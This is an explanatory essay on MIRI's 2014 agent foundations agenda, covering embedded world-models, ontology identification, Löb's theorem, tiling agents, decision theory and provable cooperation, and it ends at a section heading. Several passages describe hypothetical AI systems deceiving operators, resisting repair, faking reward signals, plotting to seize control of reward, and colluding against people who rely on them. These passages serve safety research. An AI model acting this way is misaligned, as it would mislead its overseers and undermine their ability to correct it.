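# MIRI's 2014 Agent Foundations Research Agenda

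## 2013–2014: Why the agenda was written and what it asks

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what it means for an agent to reason, decide and pursue goals well, with the aim of making AI alignment possible. The name comes from a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which described itself as a Berkeley-based nonprofit doing basic research on smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2016). MIRI had turned to full-time technical research in 2013, and the agenda, published in December 2014, set out what that research would be. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that researchers should solve certain theoretical problems about reasoning agents before anyone builds a machine smarter than its makers.

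Six supporting papers, one for each topic, gave the technical detail. In July 2016, a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced that the document had a new title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, to distinguish it from a second MIRI agenda, on machine-learning systems. Springer reprinted it under that title in 2017, in the anthology *The Technological Singularity*. The first version said that theory must "come first" wherever mistakes can cost lives, whereas Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask only that "certain theoretical insights" come first in the revised text, a weaker claim that is much easier to defend. "Drastically easier" also became "markedly easier", and a passage headed "What If This Work is Irrelevant?" was cut to a sentence.

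### The argument

Soares and Fallenstein argue that most goals would give a superintelligent system (one smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) incentives to take resources humans use, to deceive its operators and to resist repair. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and people already use many of the resources within reach. A machine with a fixed goal would also do worse by that goal if somebody switched it off or rewrote it. A competent system would have these incentives even without a lust for power. People also couldn't count on it to share, because a sense of fairness, like a lust for power, comes from human evolutionary history.

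Soares and Fallenstein argue that a clean test record cannot justify confidence that a smarter system will behave well. Their example is a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. Its task was to produce an oscillator, a circuit that gives off a repeating signal. It turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. A smarter system would find plans even further from anything its testers had imagined, and one failure could be catastrophic.

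The example is a problem for theory as well, since a proof about an idealised circuit would have missed the radio. But Soares and Fallenstein want formal understanding in addition to tests, not in place of them. In *MIRI's Approach*, an essay of July 2015, Soares called extensive testing essential but not sufficient. They also want a precise statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve and a precise account of why this particular system solves it. The account has to wait until there is a system, but they argue that work on the statement could begin in 2014.

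Their model for such work is computer chess. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that a machine like Charles Babbage's calculator could do algebra because each step follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the full tree, but programmers can use the idealised solution to understand what a practical chess heuristic approximates. Soares and Fallenstein write that without it, confidence in any such heuristic would be hard to justify. They want to find a comparable idealised solution for general intelligence.

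The chess analogy shows well that an unusable solution can clear up a real confusion, but it supports the rest of the argument less than it needs to. Shannon started from a game with agreed rules, a definition of checkmate and a player who sits outside the board. The problems in the agenda exist because general intelligence has no such starting point, and the analogy assumes that a statement as clean as Shannon's can be found.

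### The objection that theory cannot come first

One early reader raised this objection when Soares announced the report online, doubting that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before developing capable machines. The reader thought the two would have to evolve together, and that even a primitive prototype would help immensely. Soares agreed that a prototype would help, but none existed, one might not exist for some time, and it seemed imprudent to neglect safety until then. Shannon's work was progress over Poe's whether or not a machine was available.

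The reader answered with the examples of bridges and aircraft, whose engineers knew the basic laws but still needed experiments because materials and air flow caused complications that nobody could derive. Soares also agreed that experiment is necessary, both before the theory, to find out which questions to ask, and after it. Their main disagreement was over whether intelligence is a single thing that heuristics approximate. The reader saw no evidence that it is, and argued that the human brain works even though it is a grab-bag of learned heuristics with no rigorous method for any of the agenda's problems. He compared looking for the underlying function to looking for El Dorado. Soares replied that anyone who can build general intelligence on limited hardware should be able to explain how to build it on unlimited hardware, which is a strictly easier task, and that no one could yet do even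 that. He accepted that accumulating heuristics might produce general intelligence, as evolution had, but he expected the result to be very hard to align.

The reader has turned out to be right about capability. Strong systems have come mainly from large-scale pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) credits this approach with large gains in mathematics and programming. Nobody needed a theory of the agenda's kind to achieve them. This is consistent with Soares and Fallenstein's warning that poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence first. But Soares's reply defended starting with theory partly because there was nothing relevant to experiment on, and that reason no longer holds, since by 2026 there is plenty.

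### Three challenges and fifteen problems

Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They divide the work of building one into three challenges: creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, formally specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct it, since early versions will contain mistakes. The first challenge, which they call highly reliable agent design, produced the most problems.

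MIRI chose problems that were tractable (concrete enough for immediate progress), uncrowded, focused on aligned systems in particular, and unsafe to delegate to machines. The agenda omits program verification, which MIRI considered crucial, because a large community was already working on it. It gives computer vision as an example of work that could be delegated. Almost any agent benefits from better eyesight, so an automated engineer would have its own reasons to do that work well. But an agent with an incentive to deceive its programmers would have no such reason to design an agent that lacks that incentive.

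Of the four criteria, the agenda meets "focused" least well. Decision theory and the study of reasoning under limited computation look like general AI theory, and Soares and Fallenstein admit that progress on them might make intelligent systems easier to build. They argue that the same progress would help alignment more, but they offer no way to measure the difference. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, count the approach among the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

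The agenda names fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one.

| Group | Problem | What a solution would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Naturalized induction | A definition of learning for an agent inside the world it learns about |
| | Ontology identification | A way to find the objects a goal refers to inside a model of the world |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | A procedure that always identifies the best available action |
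| | Logical counterfactuals | An account of what follows if a fixed algorithm gives an output it does not give |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | A way for a limited reasoner to approximate coherent probabilities over logical theories |
| | Logical priors | Starting probabilities for unproved logical sentences |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | Reliable reasoning about agents smarter than the reasoner |
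| | Löbian obstacle | Justified trust in an agent with a similar proof system, without paradox |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | Reasoning that reflects the agent's own possible flaws |
| | Utility indifference | Goals that switch on demand, with no incentive to cause or prevent the switch |
| | Domesticity | A safe incentive to have little impact on the world |
| Value specification | Multi-level world-models | Models built from sense data in which a goal's objects can be found |
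| | Ambiguity identification | Detection of what the training data leaves open |
| | Operator modeling | A model of the operator from which preferences can be read |
| | Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | Norms for acting when unsure what one ought to do |

### Learning about a world that contains the learner

The two world-model problems come first because they concern the statement of the task itself. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, begins with the best statement available, which Ray Solomonoff gave in 1964. An environment sends an agent one bit per turn, and the agent must predict the next. Three choices make this exact. The possible environments are all Turing machines, that is, all computer programs. The agent states a probability that the next bit is 1 and receives a logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors heavily. And simple environments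 count for more: a program M whose description takes |M| bits has weight 2^(−|M|). If S_M(A) is the total score of agent A on environment M, its overall score is

SI(A) = Σ_M 2^(−|M|) · S_M(A).

There are 2^N possible descriptions of N bits, so each description must get less weight as N grows. These weights lead directly to an ideal solution, Solomonoff induction. It starts with every program at its weight, eliminates each program that fails to print the bit just seen, and predicts the next bit from the weights of the remaining programs. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the true probabilities for any computable source. The method needs infinite computation, but like the chess tree, it is useful as an ideal to approximate.

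In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the problem to agents that act. Each turn, the agent also outputs an action, and each observation includes a numerical reward. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, uses Solomonoff's weighted set of programs. It calculates the expected reward of every sequence of actions up to some horizon, then takes the first action in the best sequence. Shane Legg and Hutter later defined a universal measure of intelligence as an agent's average reward over all environments, with the same simplicity weights.

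Solomonoff's and Hutter's constructions both place the agent outside its world. Soares pictures a wall between the two, with one slit for Solomonoff's observations and a second for Hutter's actions. A real agent is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, and a smaller version of Solomonoff's method does not solve this problem. An inductor that considers only programs running for at most t steps per turn must itself run for more than t steps per turn to simulate them all. The world that contains it must also run for more than t steps per turn, so the inductor does not consider that world and gives probability zero to its own existence.

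Naturalized induction is the problem of restating Solomonoff's three choices for an agent inside the world. This requires saying which environments contain a given algorithm and what "contain" means, what counts as success when the agent might build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, and what simplicity means for such worlds. Soares uses a small game called Heating Up to show what is lost without answers. A box offers one prize for a simple action, or ten if the agent cracks it open, which takes a great deal of computation. The box also holds a thermometer, and destroys every prize if the agent runs too hot. Whether the agent can win ten therefore depends on its hardware and on how it computes. Hutter's environments receive only the finished action, so two programs with identical outputs get identical scores, even if one is efficient and the other would overheat.

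A reader of the online announcement suggested giving the agent heat sensors so that it could observe facts about its embedding (So8res, 2015, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models*; So8res is Soares's screen name). This would help an agent in a real room, but it does not fix the definition, because Hutter's environment has to generate the sensor reading without access to the computation that produces the heat.

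In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) rebuilt much of the agenda around this difficulty. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on. Emmy has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and alter herself, and consists of parts that may work against one another. These four features lead to four subproblems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (building a smarter successor that stays faithful to its maker's goals) and subsystem alignment (dealing with parts of an agent that acquire goals of their own). Subsystem alignment has no counterpart among the fifteen problems of 2014.

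Demski and Garrabrant trace the problem with world-models to an assumption called realizability, that the true world is one of the learner's hypotheses. Emmy's hypotheses cannot include the true world in full detail. With Bayesian learning, her predictions still never fall behind those of any hypothesis on her list by more than a fixed amount, which depends on how much weight the hypothesis had at the start. But her beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and her estimates of hidden causes may be badly wrong. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a partial solution by Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, called the reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, and normally it cannot handle programs that consult the oracle itself. A reflective oracle can, because it answers at random when a definite answer would create a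 contradiction. Agents with such an oracle can be part of the worlds they reason about, but they need unlimited processing power. This leaves half the problem unsolved, since an embedded agent must be smaller than its world.

Work on this line continued in 2025, and Hutter himself had joined it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the most direct repair of AIXI, which treats the agent's own actions as part of the sequence to predict. People had generally assumed that this repair fails. Wyeth and Hutter proved that it can fail even in about the simplest environment possible, where the reward bit copies the action bit. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the predictor gives to the true rewards shrinks to zero. An adversary would choose these sequences, but nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce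 them itself. With a standard correction to the probabilities, the predictor does learn every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter think better of the version of AIXI that MIRI researchers built with reflective oracles, which they call perhaps underappreciated. They think its serious limitation is again unbounded computation, which leaves unclear how it treats an agent that improves itself.

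Meulemans and colleagues, a Google-led group that includes Hutter, took the use of reflective oracles further. Their agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes the agent together with its surroundings, and predict their own future actions as well as what they will perceive. With reflective oracles, the group built a set of hypotheses that includes all computable universes and still contains the true one when several such agents interact. For idealised agents, this answers two of Soares's three questions: which worlds to consider and how to weigh them. The agents are still scored by reward, which leaves the answer to the third question unchanged. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel departed further from AIXI in late 2021 with infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy explains as an approach to naturalized induction in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism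 with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). It uses sets of probability distributions where a Bayesian uses a single distribution, so the hypotheses need not include a complete description of the true world.

### Goals about the world, and where to find diamond in it

Even if an agent is assumed to be separate from its environment, reward is a problem because it depends on what the agent observes, while the designers care about what actually happens. Soares gives the example of an agent that sees through a camera and receives reward when smiling human faces appear. An agent that scores well on the Legg–Hutter measure will very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. The designers could instead give out the reward themselves and punish any attempt to seize control of it. A sufficiently capable agent would then learn that humans control the reward, and would keep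 them content while looking for a way to take control permanently.

So the measure should score the history of the world, which requires a way to interpret that history. Soares uses the example of a goal with no philosophy in it, making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent's model of the world is a program together with a record of inputs and outputs, and nothing in it is labeled "carbon". To score the outcome, something must find the atoms in the program. This is called ontology identification, an ontology being the set of things that a theory or a goal assumes to exist. If the agent then discovers that physics is quantum-mechanical, its improved model will not contain little balls with bonds between them. Some pattern in the new model still corresponds to what people call atoms if the model is accurate, but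 the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases that a goal written for the old model does not settle, and the problem is far worse for human goals.

Demski and Garrabrant still listed this problem as open in 2019, under the name ontological crises. They saw reason for hope because everything humans value exists in high-level models of tables, chairs and people, and humans keep their values when their knowledge of the lower levels changes radically. So some concepts survive a change in physical theory, but it is unclear which ones.

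Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that bears directly on this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, but each explains them with different hidden variables, or latents. The theorem requires only that the two parts are statistically independent once the value of either agent's latent is known. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be, exactly when she could also work out her latent from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural.

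Both directions of the proof are short. If each part alone determines Alice's latent, the two parts share that information. Everything they share must pass through Bob's latent, so his latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use either part as his latent. Alice's guarantee must cover both choices, so each part alone must determine her latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and distant chunks are independent once the temperature is known. A physicist who predicts the gas equally well using quite different basic concepts must therefore have a model that includes temperature, at least implicitly. The result also holds under approximation, which matters because the interesting cases are rarely exact.

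Applied to Soares's example, the theorem implies that "diamond" would carry over from the old physics to the new if it were a natural latent over some parts of the world about which both theories agree. This is an advance on 2015, when Soares could only say that a correspondence seemed plausible, but it is still far from a method. Natural latents do not always exist. Where one does, the theorem shows that a translation exists but does not locate it inside Bob's model, and Wentworth and Lorell leave the agents the hard task of working out which words refer to which latents. They also do not show that the things people most want an AI system to protect, such as the "flourishing humans" on Soares's list, meet the conditions that temperature meets.

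## 2013–2026: Agents that reason about their copies and successors

An agent may share its world with copies of itself and with smarter machines that it built. Soares and Fallenstein treat copies under decision theory and successors under Vingean reflection, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, matters for both. It prevents an agent from fully trusting a successor that reasons as it does, and it allows two programs to cooperate where game theory predicts that each will betray the other.

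### Löb's theorem

Take a formal system S, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Because a number can encode a proof, S can express claims about its own proofs. Write S ⊢ φ for "S proves φ", and □φ for the sentence inside S that says a proof of φ exists. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 is:

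if S ⊢ (□φ → φ), then S ⊢ φ.

In words, S can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it can prove φ itself. This is surprising because the statement looks like a harmless expression of confidence that S should be able to prove for any sentence φ.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency. Suppose S proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to S as a new axiom. The enlarged system then proves that S has no proof of φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, since adding "not φ" causes a contradiction only if S proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so S proves φ. Conversely, Gödel's theorem is the special case of Löb's in which φ is a contradiction, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*.

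### Trusting a smarter successor

An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot work out what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein contrast verifying that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, which engineers can do, with verifying an AI that must command a whole war and will come up with strategies nobody listed. The agent building a successor faces the second kind of problem. The principle rules out backward induction, which plans from the last step to the first by computing every later choice. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Fallenstein and Soares's paper on the topic, adds that the usual expected utility framework also violates the principle. Fallenstein and Soares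 turned to formal proof because it was the best available model of abstract reasoning, though they thought real agents were unlikely to rely on proofs alone.

Suppose a parent takes an action only if S proves the action safe, and its successor follows the same rule with the same S. If the successor takes action a, the parent knows that S proves a is safe, written □Safe(a). To approve the successor without predicting its actions, the parent needs S to prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every possible a. But by Löb's theorem, S then proves Safe(a) for every a, including the disastrous ones. A parent whose proofs are reliable therefore cannot trust all of its successor's proofs in this way, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

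Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used the term "tiling agents" for designs that approve successors of the same design, as a tile repeats across a floor. The simplest remedy gives each successor a weaker system. Let PA+1 be PA with an extra axiom stating that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with an axiom stating that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. An agent using PA+10 can prove that a successor's PA+9 is consistent, but each generation loses a level, and after ten generations none are left. Herreshoff's "waterfall" replaces this finite sequence with an endless descending one. *Vingean Reflection*, a report on the open problems from a MIRI summer workshop, explains that the agent then puts off its goal because it trusts its future self to achieve it, and its future selves do the same forever. A modified waterfall avoids this procrastination paradox, but the agent still has to change itself at each step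 to remain trustworthy to its past self.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a more satisfying remedy, called model polymorphism, in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They used a copy of HOL4's logic inside HOL4, so that the outer logic could reason about the inner one. The outer logic can show that whatever the inner logic proves is true, but only by also assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinity so large that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. The inner logic lacks that assumption, so it cannot show the same for another copy inside itself. With n+1 of these infinities, each larger than the last, the outer logic can show that an inner logic assuming n of them proves only truths. So far, this is another descending chain.

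The improvement comes from leaving the number open. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file, but may replace any part of itself, including the part that vets replacements. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, along with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let L(t) mean that there are t nested infinities of the required kind. Before installing v, the system demands a proof that

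for all t, L(t) → Safe(t, v).

In the outer logic, the existence of this proof implies only that L(t+1) → Safe(t, v), so the index in the assumption has gone up by one. But the current version is safe for t+1 updates as long as its replacement is safe for t. The two shifts cancel, so every version can require the same proof as the one before. This approach requires assuming L(t) for every t at the outset. Fallenstein and Kumar left building an actual self-modifying system to future work.

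Even an agent with this design trusts its copies only about later decisions. In the workshop report's example, an agent facing a hard decision sees an exact copy, in the same situation, choose an action. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, but it cannot simply do the same, because that would require trusting the copy about the present decision. An agent that proves a difficult result and writes it in a notebook also cannot use the result a week later. The note shows that a proof existed, but Löb's theorem prevents the agent from inferring the result from that. One commenter thought that agents should refuse to imitate, because otherwise a reliable predictor could announce that an agent was about to take some arbitrary action, and the agent would conclude that the action was safe and take it. The report was then changed to require that the copy had done its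 own checking.

Designers can also avoid the obstacle by restricting what the machine may change. A reader of *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with the tiling-agents programme, preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and lets everything below it become very powerful. Fallenstein and Kumar's example partly supports this, because if no update may touch the replacement mechanism, its designers have to establish the reliability of its proof checker only once. The Löbian obstacle matters for systems that rewrite their own standards of proof, and it is unclear whether anyone needs to build those. Abram Demski has continued the work in a less restrictive setting. His mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, from the research training programme MATS, describes a model with two logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to unproved claims.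 One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, and he asks when one should trust the other.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider a deterministic agent playing once against an exact copy of itself, without communication.

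Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act only by what it causes. The agent cannot affect its copy, so it assigns the copy a fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both copies defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. The calculation depends on outcomes in which identical programs do different things, which cannot happen.

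The opponent need not be an exact copy. Suppose it matches the agent's choice 98% of the time. Evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's own act as evidence about everything else, gives

cooperate: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 0 = 1.96
defect: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04.

With these payoffs, cooperation has the higher expected value whenever the match rate is above 75%. A causal decision theorist rejects the calculation because it gives the opponent a 98% chance of cooperating in the first line and a 2% chance in the second, even though the agent's act does not cause that difference. The agent may learn something about its opponent by noticing its own choice, but it must still use the same value of p in both lines, and the expected value of defection is then again higher by 1.

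Evidential reasoning gives the right answer when an agent faces its copy, but the wrong answer in some other problems. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that trades stocks and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can perfectly predict the agent, sends it a letter asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays because paying would be evidence of no scandal, even though it does nothing to prevent one. Such an agent loses $100.2 million on average, while an agent that always refuses loses $0.6 million.

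Causal decision theory handles the letter correctly but fails if the researcher's threat is real. In that case, the researcher has a virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and releases it only if the agent is sure to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a causal agent pays. The researcher can predict this and releases the virus. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory avoids both losses. It chooses a policy, a complete rule for what to do on each possible observation, as if the agent had not yet observed anything. The best policy in both cases is to refuse.

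### Programs that cooperate by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied programs that can read each other's source code before playing (*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2014). An earlier program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against a copy with a single changed comment. FairBot instead cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it as long as PA proves only true statements.

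FairBot cooperates when it plays itself, even though each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If a proof of φ exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. PA can verify this by inspecting the code, so PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ φ. So the proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". Then □A → B and □B → A, which together give □(A and B) → (A and B), so by Löb's theorem both cooperate.

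Two copies of FairBot cooperate because each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. If a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, two copies of it defect, even though its rule sounds friendlier. The proof is the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates". So these results depend on how a program is written as well as on how well it predicts.

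FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues defend taking the 3 by joking that the common cold "cooperates" with its host by staying mild, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. Their PrudentBot adds a second check and cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot and PrudentBot pass this check, but CooperateBot fails. The second check has to use PA+1 because proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating. That depends on the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove.

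No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues also say that their results do not yet imply that intelligent agents will cooperate, because perfectly reliable exchange of source code is an artificial assumption and the proof searches might take too long to be practical.

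Later work has reduced the second difficulty. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, extends the result to a FairBot that considers only proofs up to length k, showing that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Levine still lists how large k must be as an open problem. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues formalized these length-limited programs in Lean 4, a proof checker, and settled the open question of how the bounded FairBot fares against the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

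They also relaxed the assumption of perfect access to code. Their programs receive a belief about the opponent, which may cover several possible programs. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency let players sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation also emerged when successful strategies spread through a population. In 2014 cooperation was the goal, but Duclaux and colleagues use it to model collusion. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and two systems that understand each other well may more easily cooperate against the people relying on them.

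### Functional decision theory and its critics

FairBot's rule is for one game, but Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a general rule in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under this rule, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. When an agent facing its copy imagines the function returning "cooperate", the copy also cooperates in that scenario because it computes the same function.

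Yudkowsky and Soares's main test is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, right 99% of the time, expected the agent to take only the opaque box. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the contents are already settled, and usually leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares take only the opaque box. But in another standard problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, they smoke, while a simple evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. They treat the two problems differently because only the predictor has a model of the agent's reasoning. They compare the agent and the model to two calculators that must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other, and call this relation subjunctive dependence.

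Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed the paper for a journal, published his criticisms online in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theorists refuse to pay blackmailers because people known to refuse rarely get blackmailed, but Schwarz objects that someone who has already received the threat can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. In another case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends that he have them even though he would be miserable.

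William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives a starker case. An agent must take one of two boxes. Left contains a visible bomb that will kill anyone who takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right. Functional decision theory recommends Left. Defenders reply that an agent disposed to take Left would almost never find a bomb there, and so would nearly always save the $100 that an agent disposed to take Right always pays. This arithmetic is correct but does not answer MacAskill's question, which is what someone should do when looking at the bomb.

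The main disagreement is whether a decision theory should evaluate an act or the procedure that produces it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a principle of fairness, under which a problem may reward agents for what they are predicted to do but not for how they decide. Someone who accepts this can still hold that the best procedure sometimes produces an irrational act. The case for functional decision theory is strongest for a person writing an agent's code, because that person is choosing a procedure. Schwarz's and MacAskill's examples count most against the theory as an account of what is rational for a person already facing the decision.

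### The missing theory of logical counterfactuals

MacAskill also argues that there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes. If so, it is unclear when a predictor's model counts as running the agent's function rather than merely being correlated with the agent. Soares and Fallenstein had raised much the same difficulty in the agenda, asking what counts as a copy if the other program is written in a different language, or does the same thing only 98% of the time. Applying functional decision theory requires an answer, because the agent must work out what else would change if its function gave a different output.

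A deeper difficulty remains even when everyone agrees on the function. A deterministic function has only one output, so supposing it has any other is a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with an agent choosing between $5 and $10. The agent looks for proofs of what it would get from each action and takes whichever looks better. Let φ be "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0". If the agent finds a proof of φ, it takes the $5. The first half of φ is then true, and so is the second, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. This proves □φ → φ, so φ is provable by Löb's theorem. An agent that finds this proof first takes the $5 for a logically valid but obviously wrong reason. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, which would have to exclude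 φ while keeping "if I cooperate, my copy cooperates".

Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, let agents predict each other without an infinite regress. They do not determine which counterfactuals an agent should use. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano showed that causal reasoners with such an oracle play the standard equilibria of game theory, so they defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even against a copy. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues described self-predicting agents that are uncertain about their own future actions and treat them as evidence about what agents with similar algorithms will do. This makes new forms of cooperation possible. But the reasoning is evidential and uses no logical counterfactuals. It can lead an agent to pay $100 million in response to a researcher's blackmail letter about a scandal, because paying is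 evidence that there is no scandal, even though it cannot prevent one.

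## 2015–2024: Logical uncertainty, outside reviews and the end of the programme

An agent that looks for proofs about its opponent or its successor often has to act before the search finishes, so it needs a good way to guess. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, with one chute where a ball goes in and two where it may come out. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability to handle that uncertainty. But someone who knows the machine's exact design may still not know where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, and almost all practical reasoning involves some of it.

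Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a digit of π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic any statement implies a true one. The laws of probability make a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, even without computing it.

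### Possibilities that may prove contradictory

The agenda splits the problem into two questions. One is what a reasoner should spread its probabilities over. For an ideal reasoner, the usual answer is complete, consistent theories, which label every sentence true or false without contradiction. A limited reasoner can't tell which theories are consistent. It can treat both exits for the ball as possible, although one contradicts the machine's design, and rule that one out when it finds the contradiction.

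The other question is which prior, or starting probabilities, to use. Peano arithmetic (PA) leaves some sentences undecided, so it can be completed in many ways, and the prior has to give these completions some probability above zero. No limited agent could hold such a prior exactly, but if a program could approximate it ever more closely, the agent could start with a rough version and refine it. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive prior in 2013, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no program can approximate it in this way.

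Their result, from a MIRI workshop in July 2013, concerns learning from examples. A single counterexample would refute a claim such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". It seems reasonable that someone who checks more and more cases of a true claim like this should approach certainty. But according to MIRI's abstract of the report, any computable method that meets this demand and some plausible coherence conditions must give arbitrarily low probabilities, in the limit, to some short true sentences of a more complex form. Such sentences say that every x has a suitable y, as in "for every number there is a larger prime".

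If a sentence of the more complex form is false, some x has no suitable y. That is a true claim of the simpler kind, so the reasoner becomes certain of it, and the probability of the false sentence falls to zero. If the true sentences all stayed above some fixed level, anyone could tell true from false by watching where the probabilities settle. Computability theory rules out such a procedure, so whatever the level, a usable prior must let some true sentences fall below it, even though this seems to go against common sense.

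### Beliefs as market prices

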